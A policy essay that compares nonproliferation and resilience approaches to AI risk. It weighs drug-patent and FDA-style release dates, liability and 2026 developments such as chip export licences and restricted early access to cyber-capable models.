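If controls only delay the spread of AI, governments have to decide how much the delay is worth. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it is worth little, and that governments should reject nonproliferation for AI. They reason that knowledge of how to build strong models is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. They recommend *resilience*, meaning steps that make harm from the spread of a capability less likely and less severe. Examples include early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

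They also think nonproliferation makes some risks worse. If only a few companies may build strong models, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw could expose all of them. Fewer outside researchers could study how models fail. A government that relies on keeping models secret may have no other defence if somebody steals one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software security. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders have benefited more than attackers because they know their own systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since teenagers could take down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

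Their argument is less convincing for biology. They say that controls on dangerous materials and equipment will also work against attackers who use AI, so governments should strengthen them. That is sensible, but strengthening these controls takes far longer than patching software, so a year's delay could prevent more harm in biology than in software. Heim and Pilz recommend that governments prepare to restrict computing for abilities that are inherently hard to defend against.

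The two sides disagree less about resilience than about what to do until it exists. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, and want governments to use the time it gives them to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions can help in the short run, but fear that governments will keep extending them because the next cheap training method will make each restriction inadequate. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong post, rejects their view of AI but accepts that some of their policies may be right. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

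### Setting a date, as with medicines

The argument from medicines is about timing:

1. Medicines are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and the law decides when copying may start.
2. AI models are also expensive to develop and cheap to copy.
3. So the law could decide when an AI capability may spread, and defenders could prepare before that date.

The second premise holds better than the comparison between chips and uranium. But the dates for medicines are meant to reward the inventor, while a date for an AI capability would be meant to protect the public. A fixed term like the 20-year patent would therefore make little sense. The delay should last as long as defenders need, which differs from one capability to another.

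AI Frontiers suggests the FDA as one of several better precedents than the IAEA for governing AI. A similar agency could test each strong model and bar the developer from releasing its weights until defenders were ready. No agency has that power now. The UK AI Security Institute tests models only when their developers agree, and the EU's rules on systemic risk do not set a release date.

National dates would also be much weaker for models. The FDA can keep Indian copies of semaglutide out of American pharmacies, but anyone in the United States could download a model that a company had lawfully released in India. If each country sets its own date, then for everyone with an internet connection

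*effective date = the earliest date in any country that has the model*

A dated rule would therefore need agreement among all the countries whose companies can build a model of that ability, and some way to deal with any that refused. It would also have to cover an ability instead of a particular model, because a rule about one company's weights would not stop another company from training an equally capable model. A drug patent, by contrast, stops a rival from selling the same molecule even if the rival discovered it independently.

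A company that owns a drug patent also has a reason to enforce it, because it loses sales to every copy. An AI developer that keeps its model private has a similar reason to sue anyone who steals it. That incentive is missing when the developer itself wants to release the weights, and the people who might suffer later do not yet know they will be affected. A public regulator would therefore have to enforce the date, and it could do so only before the release.

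Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using liability after harm occurs because they think the best safeguards change too quickly for traditional licensing. They would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm, which would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards without waiting for officials to specify them. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability fits AI better than rules based on predicted risks, but doubt that courts could easily establish causation. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to collect public information and write a persuasive email. Each step looks harmless by itself, and only the criminal's plan makes them fraud.

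Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million. A company with $50 billion would have good reason to spend money to prevent it. A start-up with $50 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $500,000. An anonymous group that posts the weights risks almost nothing. Governments could require developers to carry insurance, but an insurer would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

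Delay also harms people who would have used the model well, as it harms patients waiting for a cheap drug. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. It also warns that controls built into hardware could leave poorer countries using an inspection system they have no part in governing. Poor countries could get around drug patents by buying from Cipla, but they would have no such supplier of advanced chips if every maker enforced the same rules.

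### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the American government decided to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case. This looks more like the old computer controls than like guarding uranium, because officials again adjusted a limit on a commercial product as the market and politics changed. A government that treated chips like fissile material would be unlikely to start considering sales of a better chip to its main rival.

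Developers have also started to give defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to one such model to find and repair flaws in their software. In September OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These measures resemble the period before a generic drug arrives, because they temporarily reserve a new capability for some users. But the company chooses when the period ends, and it cannot stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model. Defenders without early access may have only a few months before an open-weight model catches up.

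Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a rumoured American executive order on testing models before release. The testing would resemble a small part of the FDA's role, but it would be voluntary. They regard the order as a fairly modest step that could give defenders more time.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS describes draft Chinese export controls as a possible shift away from the government's long support for open-weight models. Restricting exports of trained models is most like the American controls on encryption, since both try to keep information inside a country. Such restrictions could still lengthen the lag for everyone else, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. But the rules would not affect models people have already downloaded.
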